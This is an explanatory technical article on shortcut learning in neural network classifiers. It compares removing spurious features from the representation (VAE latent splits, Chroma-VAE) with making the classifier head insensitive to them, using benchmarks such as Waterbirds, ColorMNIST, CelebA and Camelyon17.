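# Representation-level and function-level invariance: two ways to stop neural networks relying on spurious features

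## Spurious features, and where in a network they can be removed

A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but not under the conditions of use. Neural network classifiers learn from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories, and they often rely on spurious features. A spurious feature used in this way is called a shortcut. For example, a network might be trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. If most of the waterbirds are photographed against water and most of the landbirds against trees, a network that responds to the background will get most of the answers right, but it will fail on a photograph of a duck on a lawn. The shape of the bird is the core feature, meaning that it determines the label and keeps predicting it whatever the background.

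Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, collected many such cases. Networks that recognised cows on grass missed them on beaches. A pneumonia classifier did well on X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others. The problem persists in newer and larger models. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) gives an example in which CLIP, a model that matches images with text, identifies a water ouzel from the water around it. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how models that answer questions about images can rely on the background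 even when the object they are asked about is absent.

### Why ordinary training picks up the background

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a network's parameters to minimise the average loss over the training examples. The loss measures how far the predictions are from the labels. It does not depend on which part of the photograph produced a prediction, and a rule based on water can beat a rule based on the bird's bill for two different reasons.

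A network may rely on a spurious feature because it is the better predictor in the training data, or because it is easier to learn, even where it is the worse predictor. A toy model in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) formalizes the second reason. The label y and the background a are each either +1 or −1, and they agree in a fraction α of the examples. The input has two coordinates, s·y for the bird and b·a for the background, where s and b set the strength of each. The bird coordinate always determines the label.

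Suppose we train a linear model on these inputs by gradient descent, starting from zero weights. The first step moves each weight in proportion to the average product of its coordinate and the label. That average is s for the bird and b(2α − 1) for the background, because examples where the background agrees with the label contribute +b and the others contribute −b. The background therefore gets the larger weight after this step whenever b(2α − 1) > s. With 95% agreement, 2α − 1 is 0.9, so this happens once the background is more than about 11% stronger than the bird.

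Longer training does not necessarily fix this, even though the mismatched photographs still have a high loss, because a large network can fit a few unusual examples without learning anything general from them. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found that ERM networks classified almost every training image correctly, including the mismatched ones, but still did poorly on new mismatched images.

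*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains networks' preference for simple features in terms of message length. One way to send someone all the labels in a dataset is to send a rule, followed by corrections wherever the rule fails. "Water means waterbird" is a short rule, but if it fails on 5% of photographs, it needs 5 corrections for 100 photographs and 500 for 10,000. A description of bird anatomy is long, but it only has to be sent once. The theory predicts that as the dataset grows, a network will switch from the shortcut to the more complex feature once the corrections saved outweigh the extra length of the rule. Networks tested on a partly synthetic benchmark switched in this way.

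Extra data help only if they include examples where the spurious feature and the label don't match. Geirhos and colleagues observe that very large datasets still contain systematic biases. If a shortcut works on every training example, relying on it causes no errors for training to correct, however large the dataset is.

The usual check on a trained network does not help either, because a standard test set is a random sample from the same collection as the training set, so the background is just as informative there. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a network that had to tell stars from moons. In training, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. The network learned these positions, so it scored well on new images with the same layout but did no better than chance once the shapes moved.

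### The encoder, the head and the two places to intervene

One can cut a classifier network in two at some inner layer and write it as

f(x) = c(h(x)).

The encoder h turns an input x into a vector of numbers z = h(x), called the representation. The head c turns that vector into a prediction. The latent space is the space of all vectors the encoder produces, and each coordinate is a latent axis.

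Suppose the bird network has two latent axes, where z₁ rises with the flatness of the bill and z₂ rises with the amount of water in the picture. A duck on a pond might be encoded as (0.9, 0.8) and the same duck on a lawn as (0.9, 0.1). Let the head compute the score 2z₁ + 3z₂ and classify the bird as a waterbird if the score is above 2.5. The duck scores 4.2 on the pond and 2.1 on the lawn, so the network misclassifies it on the lawn.

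One can fix this in either the encoder h or the head c. The first option is to build or edit h so that the water coordinate disappears, or sits in a separate block that the head never receives. This is representation-level invariance, meaning that the representation does not carry the background, or does not change with it. The second option is to leave the water coordinate in place and train c until the coordinate's coefficient falls from 3 to 0. This is function-level invariance, meaning that the prediction does not change with the background, whatever the representation contains.

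If one axis encodes the bill, the other encodes the water, and the head is linear, both repairs lead to the same predictions. Learned latent spaces rarely separate factors this cleanly. If the two axes instead encoded "bill plus water" and "bill minus water", deleting either one would also remove information about the bill. Factors that share axes or directions in this way are called entangled.

### Variational autoencoders and beta

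Anyone who wants to delete the water axis first needs an encoder that has one. A common starting point is the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that learns to compress images and redraw them, without using labels. For each image the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for every latent axis. The system draws a random z from those bell curves, and a second network, the decoder, reconstructs the image from z. Training minimises

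reconstruction error + β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The term q(z|x) stands for the bell curves that the encoder assigns to image x, and p(z) is a fixed reference with an independent standard bell curve on each axis. The KL divergence measures how far q(z|x) departs from p(z). An axis that keeps mean 0 and spread 1 for every image adds nothing to the KL divergence, but it also carries no information about the image. To carry information, an axis has to depart from the reference, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that departure. An ordinary VAE has β = 1; a β-VAE usually has a higher value.

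Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, show the effect on pictures of a blurred spot that varies only in its horizontal and vertical position on a black canvas. The ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four axes, while the network with β at 150 used two. Raising β also makes the reconstruction less faithful, because less information gets through. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) traces both effects to β's control over how much variance the model allows around each reconstructed image.

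Increasing β may not separate the background from the bird. According to *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019), a larger β enforces independence between the axes for a given image, which is not the same as independence across the whole collection. The two factors are also not independent in the bird photographs. If water and waterbirds nearly always occur together, pressure towards independent axes does little to make the network encode them on separate axes.

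### The Jacobian

The corresponding tool for work on the head is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a function's outputs with respect to its inputs. The head 2z₁ + 3z₂ has the Jacobian (2, 3), so increasing the water coordinate z₂ raises the score by three times as much. A head with ten classes and fifty latent axes has a Jacobian with ten rows and fifty columns, and each column lists how strongly each class score responds to one axis. For a nonlinear function, the entries depend on the input. The head z₁·z₂ has the Jacobian (z₂, z₁), so its score responds more strongly to water when the bill is flatter.

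A sensitivity penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows with the change in output along chosen directions, here the water column. Minimising it pushes the 3 towards 0 and leaves the 2 alone. But derivatives describe small changes, and the step from a forest to a lake is large, so a small entry at the training images does not by itself guarantee a stable prediction.

It is an open question whether it matters if one repairs the encoder or the head, and when the two repairs have the same effect. In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) favour repairing the head because, they argue, splitting a latent space is brittle when the shortcut is high-dimensional and entangled with the content. Whether they are right about this is also open.

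### The test beds

Most of the evidence comes from four image collections, and they differ in ways that matter for reading the results.

ColorMNIST, in the version from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), starts from a standard set of handwritten digits. Digits 0–4 form one class and 5–9 the other. The recipe flips 25% of the labels at random, so that even perfect reading of the digits gives only 75% accuracy. It then colours each image red or green. In training the colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, and in the shifted test 10% of the time. (The original has two training sets, with 80% and 90% agreement, so that a method can compare them. Pal and colleagues use a single set at 90%, as do Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Chroma-VAE*.)

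A classifier that uses only colour therefore scores 90% in training and 10% in the shifted test, while one that uses only the digit can score 75% in both. When colour and digit predict different labels in the training data, colour is correct three times out of four (0.9 × 0.25 against 0.1 × 0.75). So the most accurate possible classifier on the training data uses colour alone, and a classifier that avoids the shortcut has lower training accuracy.

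The Waterbirds dataset implements the running example. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto water scenes (ocean or lake) and land scenes (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from another. In the training set, 95% of the images in each class have the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each class appears equally often on both backgrounds. The bird fully determines the label, so the background is easier to use but not more accurate. The spurious feature is also a whole scene, whereas in ColorMNIST it is one of two colours.

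CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. The usual task is to predict whether the hair is blond, with gender as the spurious feature. The two are correlated in the unedited photographs, where only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Yang et al. and Pal et al. also use a second task, in which the label is "attractive" and the spurious feature is smiling.

Camelyon17, the medical example, appears in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for changes in data between training and use. This version contains small patches of lymph-node tissue from five Dutch hospitals, and the task is to predict whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the validation data and a fifth the test data. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides, and the test hospital's patches look the most distinctive. Test accuracy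 varies so much between training runs that *WILDS* requires ten runs with different random seeds, compared with three for most of its other datasets.

In Camelyon17, knowing the hospital alone does not help predict the label, although Pal and colleagues describe the two as spuriously correlated. According to the documentation in *WILDS*, the dataset's builders selected equal numbers of tumour and normal patches for each hospital and split. Staining is still a nuisance factor, a source of variation that should not affect the prediction, but a good score on Camelyon17 is weaker evidence that a model avoids shortcuts than a good score on Waterbirds.

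### Worst-group accuracy, and training without counterexamples

Average accuracy can hide a shortcut completely. Researchers therefore divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, which gives four groups in Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group comes out lowest:

min over groups g of P(f(x) = y | g).

A classifier that uses only the background would get every waterbird on water and every landbird on land right, and every other image wrong. Its average accuracy would be 95%, because Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups in their test average by their share of the training data, but its worst-group accuracy would be 0%.

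Reweighting methods are meant to raise that figure by making the neglected examples count for more in training. One such method, *Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), trains a first network briefly, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network with those examples repeated many times.

All this depends on having shortcut-conflicting examples, in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label, such as the 56 waterbirds on land. Pal and colleagues remove these and the landbirds on water to make the task harder, and Yang and colleagues do the same with the minority groups of CelebA. Pal and colleagues argue that such examples can also be missing in practice, particularly when medical researchers pool images from institutions with different equipment.

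Without those examples, a rule that uses the background and a rule that uses the bird give the same answer on every training image, so they have the same training loss however the images are weighted. Once JTT's first network has learned either rule, it makes no mistakes on the training images, so JTT has no images to repeat. The labels also do not show which feature is the core one, since the same images and labels could equally well train a detector of lakes. To select the rule that uses the bird, a method needs something beyond the training labels, such as an assumption that the spurious feature is the simpler one, or a person who points it out.

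## What an invariant representation and an invariant function are

Let X be an input, Y its label and S a nuisance factor, such as the background of a bird photograph. As before, the classifier is f(X) = c(h(X)). "Invariant to the background" can mean several things, and a network can meet one definition but fail another.

Two definitions are statistical. The stricter one requires the representation to be independent of the background:

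h(X) ⊥ S.

Across the whole dataset, the representation of a photograph then gives no help in guessing its background. The looser one requires this only among photographs with the same label:

h(X) ⊥ S | Y.

Here waterbirds must have the same distribution of representations on water as on land, and so must landbirds. The representation may still help predict the background, but only by revealing the species. Both conditions can also be applied to predictions by replacing h(X) with f(X).

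One can also define invariance photograph by photograph. Write X(s) for the photograph we would have had if the background had been s and everything else had stayed the same. The representation is invariant if

h(X(s)) = h(X(s′)) for all backgrounds s and s′,

and the function is invariant if

f(X(s)) = f(X(s′)) for all s and s′.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) calls the condition on f "counterfactual invariance", because it compares the actual photograph with a hypothetical one. Pal and colleagues use the term "functionally invariant" for much the same idea.

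The last definition is local. Suppose that changing the background moves the representation along a direction d in the latent space. The function is locally invariant at a point z if the derivative of the head along d is zero there:

J_c(z) d = 0,

where J_c is the Jacobian of the head.

### Which independence test to use

Checking the counterfactual definition requires pairs of inputs that differ only in S. One can make such pairs for Waterbirds by pasting the same bird onto another background, but not for most datasets. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for a consequence of counterfactual invariance that one can measure in ordinary data. They proved that an invariant classifier must satisfy an independence condition. Which condition applies depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

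Suppose a network has to predict a film's star rating from the text of a review, without relying on the film's genre. The reviewer's rating shapes the text, so the label causes the input. Rating and genre may be correlated, for example if the dataset only includes films with at least 100 reviews and only excellent horror films get that many. An invariant classifier can use only the parts of the text that the genre does not affect. These parts still correlate with the genre, because they reflect the rating. The correlation disappears among reviews with the same rating, so the right test is whether the classifier's output f(X) is independent of the genre S given the rating Y, written f(X) ⊥ S | Y.

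Now suppose the network must predict how many readers will vote a product review helpful, without relying on whether the review is positive. Here the text causes the votes. Book reviews may be more positive than other reviews, and book buyers may also be more willing to vote reviews helpful, which makes positive reviews look more helpful than they are. An invariant classifier uses the parts of the text that sentiment does not affect, such as clarity. Clarity and sentiment are unrelated in the data as a whole, so the right test is whether the prediction is independent of sentiment, f(X) ⊥ S.

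Holding the votes fixed would create a link in this second case. A badly written review with many votes probably got them because it was about a book, and book reviews are more positive. Among reviews with equal votes, bad writing therefore goes with positive sentiment, and an invariant classifier would fail the conditional test. (If the correlation between votes and sentiment came from how someone selected the data, and not from a common cause, the conditional test would be the right one again, provided that the correlation is purely spurious.)

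Bird photographs are like the film reviews. The species determines what the camera records, and the correlation between species and background comes from how the dataset was put together, so the right condition is independence from the background given the label.

Veitch and colleagues compared two training penalties on BERT, a language model, which they trained to predict ratings from Amazon clothing reviews. A few common words in the reviews carried one of two meaningless suffixes, which were correlated with the rating. The unconditional penalty discouraged dependence between the model's output and the suffix across all reviews, while the conditional penalty discouraged it among reviews with the same rating. When the researchers swapped the suffixes, the predicted rating changed in 1.4% of reviews with the best conditional penalty and in 2.8% with the best unconditional one. The best unconditional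 penalty also made the models much less accurate. In another test, the models predicted the product category and the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives. The unconditional penalty made these models more sensitive to the swap than ordinary training did.

### A perfect classifier that fails the independence test

Requiring a classifier to pass the unconditional test can greatly reduce its accuracy when the label and the nuisance factor are strongly correlated. Suppose half of the photographs show waterbirds, half have water in the background, and the bird type matches the background in 90% of them. A classifier that ignores the background and identifies every bird correctly will predict "waterbird" for 90% of the photographs with water and 10% of those with land. Its predictions are not independent of the background, so it fails the test.

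A classifier that does satisfy f(X) ⊥ S has to predict "waterbird" at the same rate p on both backgrounds. On water the true rate is 0.9, so the classifier must be wrong on a fraction of at least |0.9 − p|. On land the true rate is 0.1, so it must be wrong on at least |p − 0.1|. The backgrounds are equally common, which makes the overall error at least

½(|0.9 − p| + |p − 0.1|) ≥ ½(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4.

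No such classifier can therefore exceed 60% accuracy on the training distribution, however good its encoder is.

This is a case of a theorem from fairness research, where S is an attribute such as sex or race. Zhao and Gordon proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) that if predictions are independent of the group, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their rates of positive labels. At least one group must then have an error rate of half that difference or more, as *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) also points out. Half the difference is 40% in the bird example.

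The classifier has to use the background to reach even 60%. With p = 0.1, for example, it could label every photograph on land correctly, but on water it would have to mislabel eight out of nine waterbirds as landbirds. A classifier that responded only to the species would have to predict "waterbird" equally often for both species, which is no better than guessing. So although the condition is meant to stop the network from using the background, the network can satisfy it more accurately by using the background in a different way.

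Independence given the label avoids the cap. The perfect classifier predicts "waterbird" for every waterbird and no landbird, so within each class its predictions don't vary with the background. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed this condition as a fairness criterion called "equalized odds", partly because it always permits the perfect predictor. Anyone who uses adversarial training or concept erasure to remove a nuisance factor from a representation faces the same choice between the two conditions. The conflict exists only when label and background are correlated, so the perfect classifier satisfies both conditions on test data where they are unrelated.

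Counterfactual invariance also permits a classifier that identifies the bird perfectly from the bird itself, but it can rule out useful evidence. Veitch and colleagues consider a feature that is present only when both the label and the nuisance factor take the value 1. The wake behind a swimming bird is roughly like this, since it requires both a waterbird and water. Changing the background from water to land removes the wake, so an invariant classifier has to ignore it, even though a wake is good evidence of a waterbird in any dataset. If the wake were the only feature available, an invariant classifier would have to give every photograph the same answer.

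### Passing the test without being invariant

An invariant classifier must pass the right independence test, but a classifier can pass it without being invariant. For example, a classifier might output "waterbird" when either the background is water or the bird faces left, but not both. If half of the birds in each combination of species and background face left, the classifier outputs "waterbird" for half of each group, so it passes both tests. But pasting any bird onto the other background flips the prediction.

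This adapts an example from Fawkes and Evans's *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023). They proved that no set of independence conditions limits how often a change in S changes a binary prediction. They also proved that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a classifier is exactly invariant only if it uses no features that S affects. If the background affected every feature, for instance by reflecting light onto the bird, only a constant prediction would be invariant.

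These results are less of a problem in practice than in theory. The left-facing classifier is correct half the time, so training for accuracy would not produce it, and the suffix experiment shows that a penalty on dependence can bring a real model close to invariance. But Veitch and colleagues could confirm this only by swapping the suffixes and counting the changed predictions, because a low measured dependence between f(X) and S would not have been enough to show it.

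### An invariant representation makes every head invariant

If h(X(s)) = h(X(s′)), any head receives the same vector for both photographs and so gives the same output. This implication also holds for the statistical versions, because any function of a variable that is independent of S is also independent of S, and this remains true when we condition on Y.

The main attraction of repairing the encoder is that other people can train heads on the representation for purposes nobody has thought of yet, and those heads will be invariant too. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) gives bounds for an approximate version of this guarantee. If S is hard to predict from the representation, every decision rule that uses the representation produces positive decisions at similar rates for the different values of S. The drawbacks also carry over to every head. In the 90% example, if h(X) is independent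 of the background, the cap of 60% applies whichever head is used.

The converse is false, since an invariant function can sit on top of a representation that is full of information about the nuisance factor. To see this, take any encoder h and head c, append a coordinate q(x) that records the background, and let the new head ignore it:

h′(x) = (h(x), q(x)),  c′(u, v) = c(u).

Then c′(h′(x)) = c(h(x)) for every input x, so the two networks make the same predictions and have the same loss. However, the second representation encodes the background.

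Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, generalizes this construction. He calls the set of all encoder-head pairs that compute the same function a fiber. One can infer a property of the encoder from the network's predictions only if every pair in the fiber shares that property. If the fiber includes pairs with an extra, unused coordinate, one cannot infer from the predictions that the background is absent from the representation.

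He also applied the construction to trained networks. One was a classifier for smiling faces in CelebA. He appended each of the 39 other annotated attributes in turn to its 512-coordinate representation. The predictions stayed identical, but a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the frozen representation) could now recover the appended attribute perfectly. Since this follows from the algebra, the probe's accuracy before the change is more informative. It shows how much irrelevant information ordinary training leaves in the representation. In PACS, a collection of objects in four visual styles, a probe recovered the style with 95% accuracy from the unmodified representation of a network trained only to recognise the objects.

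The two kinds of invariance coincide if the head is injective, meaning that it never maps two different representations to the same output. If the output then stays the same when the background changes, the representation must stay the same too. Classification heads are rarely injective. The output of a linear head that turns 512 coordinates into two scores does not change along at least 510 independent directions, so the representation can encode the background along those directions without affecting the scores.

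### Equal accuracy, different representations

An appended coordinate is artificial, so Sevetlidis also compared networks that learned their representations in training. He used Waterbirds and a ResNet-18, a standard image network, pretrained on a large photograph collection and fitted with a linear head. He compared ERM with four other methods. A deterministic bottleneck and a variational one, which adds noise, both restrict how much information the representation can carry. A third method penalises changes in the representation that result from altering the image, and a fourth, supervised contrastive training, pulls together the representations of images with the same label.

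He trained each method with ten random seeds. For each seed, he picked the version whose validation accuracy and loss were closest to the ERM network's, allowing a difference of up to one percentage point in accuracy and 0.05 in loss. The background probe is a classifier that predicts water or land from the frozen representation, and its chance level is 50%. All figures are percentages, with the standard deviation across seeds.

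| Training method | Test accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Background probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.7 ± 1.4 | 59.0 ± 11.7 | 88.7 ± 0.5 |
| Deterministic bottleneck | 88.3 ± 1.2 | 55.2 ± 8.4 | 82.1 ± 2.7 |
| Variational bottleneck | 88.8 ± 1.0 | 54.5 ± 7.8 | 85.5 ± 1.2 |
| Augmentation invariance | 89.0 ± 1.3 | 63.1 ± 11.9 | 89.3 ± 0.5 |
| Supervised contrastive | 88.8 ± 1.8 | 60.0 ± 7.6 | 89.3 ± 0.6 |

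Test accuracy varies by just over one point between methods, while the probe's accuracy varies by seven. Sevetlidis also measured the representations' effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which they vary substantially, and found about 36 for ERM but only about 2 for either bottleneck. The background was still easy to recover from the bottleneck representations.

Models whose representations carried less information about the background did not have better worst-group accuracy. Both bottlenecks scored lower than ERM, while augmentation invariance scored higher, although its representation revealed slightly more about the background. However, the gaps of four or five points are small compared with the variation between seeds, so the results don't establish a ranking of the methods on this measure. The study also did not test complete removal of background information, since the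 lowest probe accuracy was still 82%. Another variant used adversarial training to remove this information from the representation, but it lowered the probe's accuracy by only 0.4 points.

### When desensitising the head equals deleting the direction

For a single direction in the latent space, one can say exactly when the two strategies give the same result. Let d be a unit vector along which the nuisance factor varies. Projecting d out replaces each representation z with

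Pz = z − (d·z)d,

which sets the component along d to zero and leaves everything else alone.

Suppose the derivative of the head along d is zero everywhere in the latent space. If we move z a distance t along d, the total change in the output is the sum of the derivatives along the way:

c(z + td) − c(z) = ∫₀ᵗ J_c(z + ud) d du = 0.

Choosing t = −d·z gives c(Pz) = c(z), so the head gives the same output whether or not we project d out first. Conversely, a head that only ever receives Pz cannot respond to d. With the encoder fixed, the two strategies therefore choose from the same set of classifiers, and the best classifier in that set is the same for both. In the earlier duck example, both repairs turn the head 2z₁ + 3z₂ into 2z₁. The duck then scores 1.8 on the pond and on the lawn. (The old threshold of 2.5 would have to come down, since water no longer adds to the score.)

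The equivalence breaks down when the penalty on the derivative is soft, as it usually is in training. Rajput (2026), in *The Matching Principle*, works out what a soft penalty leaves behind in a linear model. Let v be the weights that the task alone would produce, and let training minimise

½‖w − v‖² + λ(d·w)².

The solution divides the weight along d by 1 + 2λ and leaves the other weights unchanged. The duck's water weight of 3 becomes 1 at λ = 1 and about 0.14 at λ = 10. The gap between the duck's scores on the pond and the lawn falls from 2.1 to 0.7 and then to 0.1, but no finite λ reduces it to zero.

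An experiment by Rajput shows that a soft penalty at practical strength can behave very differently from a projection. He added strong noise along 16 known directions to test images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. A small network reached 75.8% accuracy with those directions projected out, 44.1% with the wrong directions projected out, and 39.9% with no treatment. Soft penalties gave 64.6% for the right directions and 61.8% for the wrong ones, so most of their benefit did not depend on picking the right directions. The experiment provides little evidence about shortcuts, because the noise did not predict the label and the penalty acted on the encoder.

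A second difference arises when the derivative is zero only near the training data. Suppose the head adds 3 to the score when the water coordinate passes 0.5 and is flat on either side. The duck on the lawn has a water coordinate of 0.1 and the duck on the pond has 0.8. The derivative is zero at both points, but the scores differ by 3 because the integral above covers the whole path between them, including the jump at 0.5, which lies in a region with no training examples.

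The penalty may also cover only some of the classes. Suppose training has fixed the waterbird score at 1.8, but the landbird score is still 2.5 − z₂. The landbird score is 1.7 on the pond, so the network predicts a waterbird there, but it rises to 2.4 on the lawn, where the network predicts a landbird. Making one score invariant does not make the prediction invariant, because the prediction depends on which score is higher.

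The difference matters when someone reuses the representation. A projection applies to every later head, but a penalty applies only to the head trained with it, so a new head trained by ERM on the same z can use the water coordinate again. Building on the first head's output is safer. Hardt and colleagues note that if a score is independent of S given Y, so is any prediction derived from that score alone.

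### Nearly invariant representations

In practice a representation will move a little when the nuisance factor changes. How much this matters depends on how steep the head is. A head is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two representations:

|c(u) − c(v)| ≤ L‖u − v‖.

Let n be a random change to the input that leaves the label alone, and measure the average squared movement of the representation by

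D = E‖h(x + n) − h(x)‖².

Rajput shows that for every L-Lipschitz head,

E|c(h(x + n)) − c(h(x))|² ≤ L²D.

The proof applies the Lipschitz condition to each pair, squares both sides and averages. If D is 0.01 and L is 5, the mean squared change in the output is at most 0.25, so the root-mean-square change is at most 0.5. The bound is the approximate counterpart of the rule that an invariant representation makes every head invariant, and it covers heads that nobody has trained yet. For small changes, where the encoder is close to linear, some head reaches the bound if the representation moves along only one direction. The bound is looser if the movement is spread over many directions, because no single linear head can respond fully to all of it.

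A small D means little unless we also know L. If we divide the representation by 10, D falls by a factor of 100. But if the head first multiplies its input by 10, the predictions stay the same and the head's Lipschitz constant becomes ten times as large.

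## Splitting the latent space into core and nuisance parts

The most direct way to keep a background away from a classifier is to divide the latent axes into a core block and a nuisance block and classify from the core block alone. The hard part is confining the background to the nuisance block. Yang and colleagues proposed Chroma-VAE to do this without telling the network what the shortcut is. It trains a first classifier that is likely to learn the shortcut, so that the shortcut is concentrated in the axes that classifier uses.

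### Chroma-VAE step by step

The method starts from a VAE and cuts its latent vector into two blocks, z₁ and z₂. (Each is now a group of axes, not a single axis.) The decoder receives both blocks and reconstructs the image from them, while a classifier receives only z₁. Training minimises

reconstruction error from (z₁, z₂) + KL divergence + λ · classification error from z₁,

where λ sets the weight of the classification error. This error affects only z₁, so training pushes z₁ to hold whatever predicts the label. The other block, z₂, serves only the reconstruction. Yang and colleagues then discard the first classifier, freeze the encoder and train a second classifier on z₂. Only the second one makes predictions.

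The ColorMNIST experiment used 32 latent axes, with 8 in z₁ and 24 in z₂. Ideally, the colour ends up in z₁ because it is the best predictor of the label, and the digit's shape ends up in z₂ because the decoder needs it. The KL term discourages storing the colour in both blocks, since that would double the penalty for storing it and hardly improve the reconstructed image. But no term in the loss prevents z₂ from keeping a small amount of colour information.

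Keeping one block, replacing the other with random noise and decoding the result shows what the kept block holds. Yang and colleagues found that keeping z₁ gave pictures with the right colour but varying digits, while keeping z₂ gave the same digit in either red or green. This check also helps in choosing the block sizes, because a z₁ that is too large stores the shape as well and leaves little for the second classifier to use.

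### Shortcuts as the cheapest predictive code

All of this assumes that the shortcut takes little information to store and predicts the label well, as it does in ColorMNIST. Storing the colour takes one bit and provides about 0.53 bits of information about the label. Storing whether the digit is above 4 also takes one bit, but provides only 0.19 bits, because a quarter of the labels are wrong.

Yang and colleagues tested the assumption on CelebA by adding a small blue patch to 90% of the photographs of blond people. They trained an ordinary classifier to recognise blond hair, then a separate decoder to reconstruct the photographs from the classifier's hidden layer. The decoder reproduced the patch sharply but the faces poorly. The classifier responded more exclusively to the patch when its hidden layer was narrower.

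The assumption fails if there is no shortcut. The shortest predictive code is then the core feature itself, which goes into z₁, where the second classifier can't use it. Yang and colleagues therefore expect their method to do better when the shortcut predicts the label more reliably. The assumption may also fail if the shortcut takes a lot of information to store, as they say a whole background can. Pal and colleagues later measured poor results for the method on Waterbirds and Camelyon17.

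### Results on digits, faces and X-rays

In 2022 Chroma-VAE compared well with ERM and JTT, the reweighting method. All figures are percentages.

| Test | ERM | JTT | Chroma-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST, shifted test | 17.8 | 63.8 | 72.4 |
| CelebA, blond hair, worst group | 29.4 | 28.3 | 54.4 |
| CelebA, "attractive", worst group | 21.5 | 30.0 | 53.1 |
| Clothing joined to digits, worst group | 0.6 | 0.8 | 73.8 |
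| Chest X-rays, worst group | 10.3 | 52.3 | 57.8 |
| Chest X-rays, average | 85.0 | 64.2 | 59.9 |

JTT hardly improves on ERM in two of the three tasks, CelebA and clothing, because their training data had no shortcut-conflicting examples. Chroma-VAE does much better on both, although its worst-group accuracies on CelebA are only a few points above the 50% expected from random guessing.

The ColorMNIST result is close to the ceiling of 75% and better than the 65.6% that Yang and colleagues got from a network trained on black-and-white digits, which had no colour to rely on. So removing the colour probably does not account for the whole gain. Their best second classifier was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the most common label among the closest training images in the latent space. This averages out many of the wrong labels in ColorMNIST.

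The X-rays came from two collections. In the training set, 90% of the images from one collection showed pneumonia and 90% of those from the other did not, so recognising the collection was enough for 90% accuracy. Chroma-VAE removed most of the accuracy gap between groups, but its average accuracy fell to 59.9%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the VAE, which probably did not model X-rays well enough to keep all the medically useful detail in z₂.

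### Why a higher beta made it worse

Yang and colleagues found that raising β in a β-VAE reduced accuracy on the shifted ColorMNIST test, although a higher β might be expected to help separate the factors. Accuracy fell from 72.4% at β = 1 to 70.3% at β = 5, 62.8% at β = 10 and 49.4% at β = 100. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 made little difference.

They suggest that the labels are responsible. Colour and digit both correlate with the label and therefore with each other. The same obstacle arises with water and waterbirds.

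That may be true, but the figures fit a simpler explanation at least as well, which is that a high β let too little information through and the second classifier lost information about the digit. Its accuracy on the training and shifted distributions fell together, to 63.1% and 62.8% at β = 10 and to 50.6% and 49.4% at β = 100. If colour had moved into z₂ and the second classifier had used it, accuracy would have stayed high on the training distribution and dropped on the shifted one.

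### Scaled down but not removed

Equal accuracy on both distributions does not show that z₂ is free of colour. When Pal and colleagues replaced the nearest-neighbour classifier with logistic regression or small neural networks, most of Chroma-VAE's robustness disappeared. They give no figures, but say this happened because training had only scaled the shortcut down in z₂.

For example, suppose z₂ has one coordinate that is 0 or 1 depending on the digit class, and another that is 0 or 0.05 depending on the colour. Two images of different classes are at least 1 apart, while two images that differ only in colour are 0.05 apart. The nearest neighbours of an image will share its class whatever their colour, so colour doesn't affect the vote. But a linear classifier can multiply the second coordinate by 20 and use it as easily as the first. Training would lead it to do so, since the colour predicts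 the class correctly 90% of the time.

A measurement by Yang and colleagues is compatible with this. They flipped the colour of every training image and recorded how far each latent axis moved. The axes in z₂ moved less than those in z₁, which would happen whether training had removed the colour or only shrunk it. If Pal and colleagues are right, the original Chroma-VAE results are an example of function-level invariance, because the representation still contained the shortcut and the choice of classifier kept it from affecting the prediction.

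### What images alone cannot settle

A better VAE would not necessarily give a cleaner split. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method is guaranteed to separate the factors behind a dataset from unlabelled examples alone without further assumptions about the data and the model.

The argument is easiest to see with two factors, bill and water, that follow independent standard bell curves. Define two new axes:

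u = (bill + water)/√2,  v = (bill − water)/√2.

The variables u and v also follow independent standard bell curves. A decoder that first converts u and v back into bill and water produces exactly the same images as the original decoder, so we cannot tell from the images whether a method has found the separate axes or the entangled ones. The theorem extends this to any distribution with independent factors, which always has infinitely many alternative sets of axes in which every new axis depends on every old factor.

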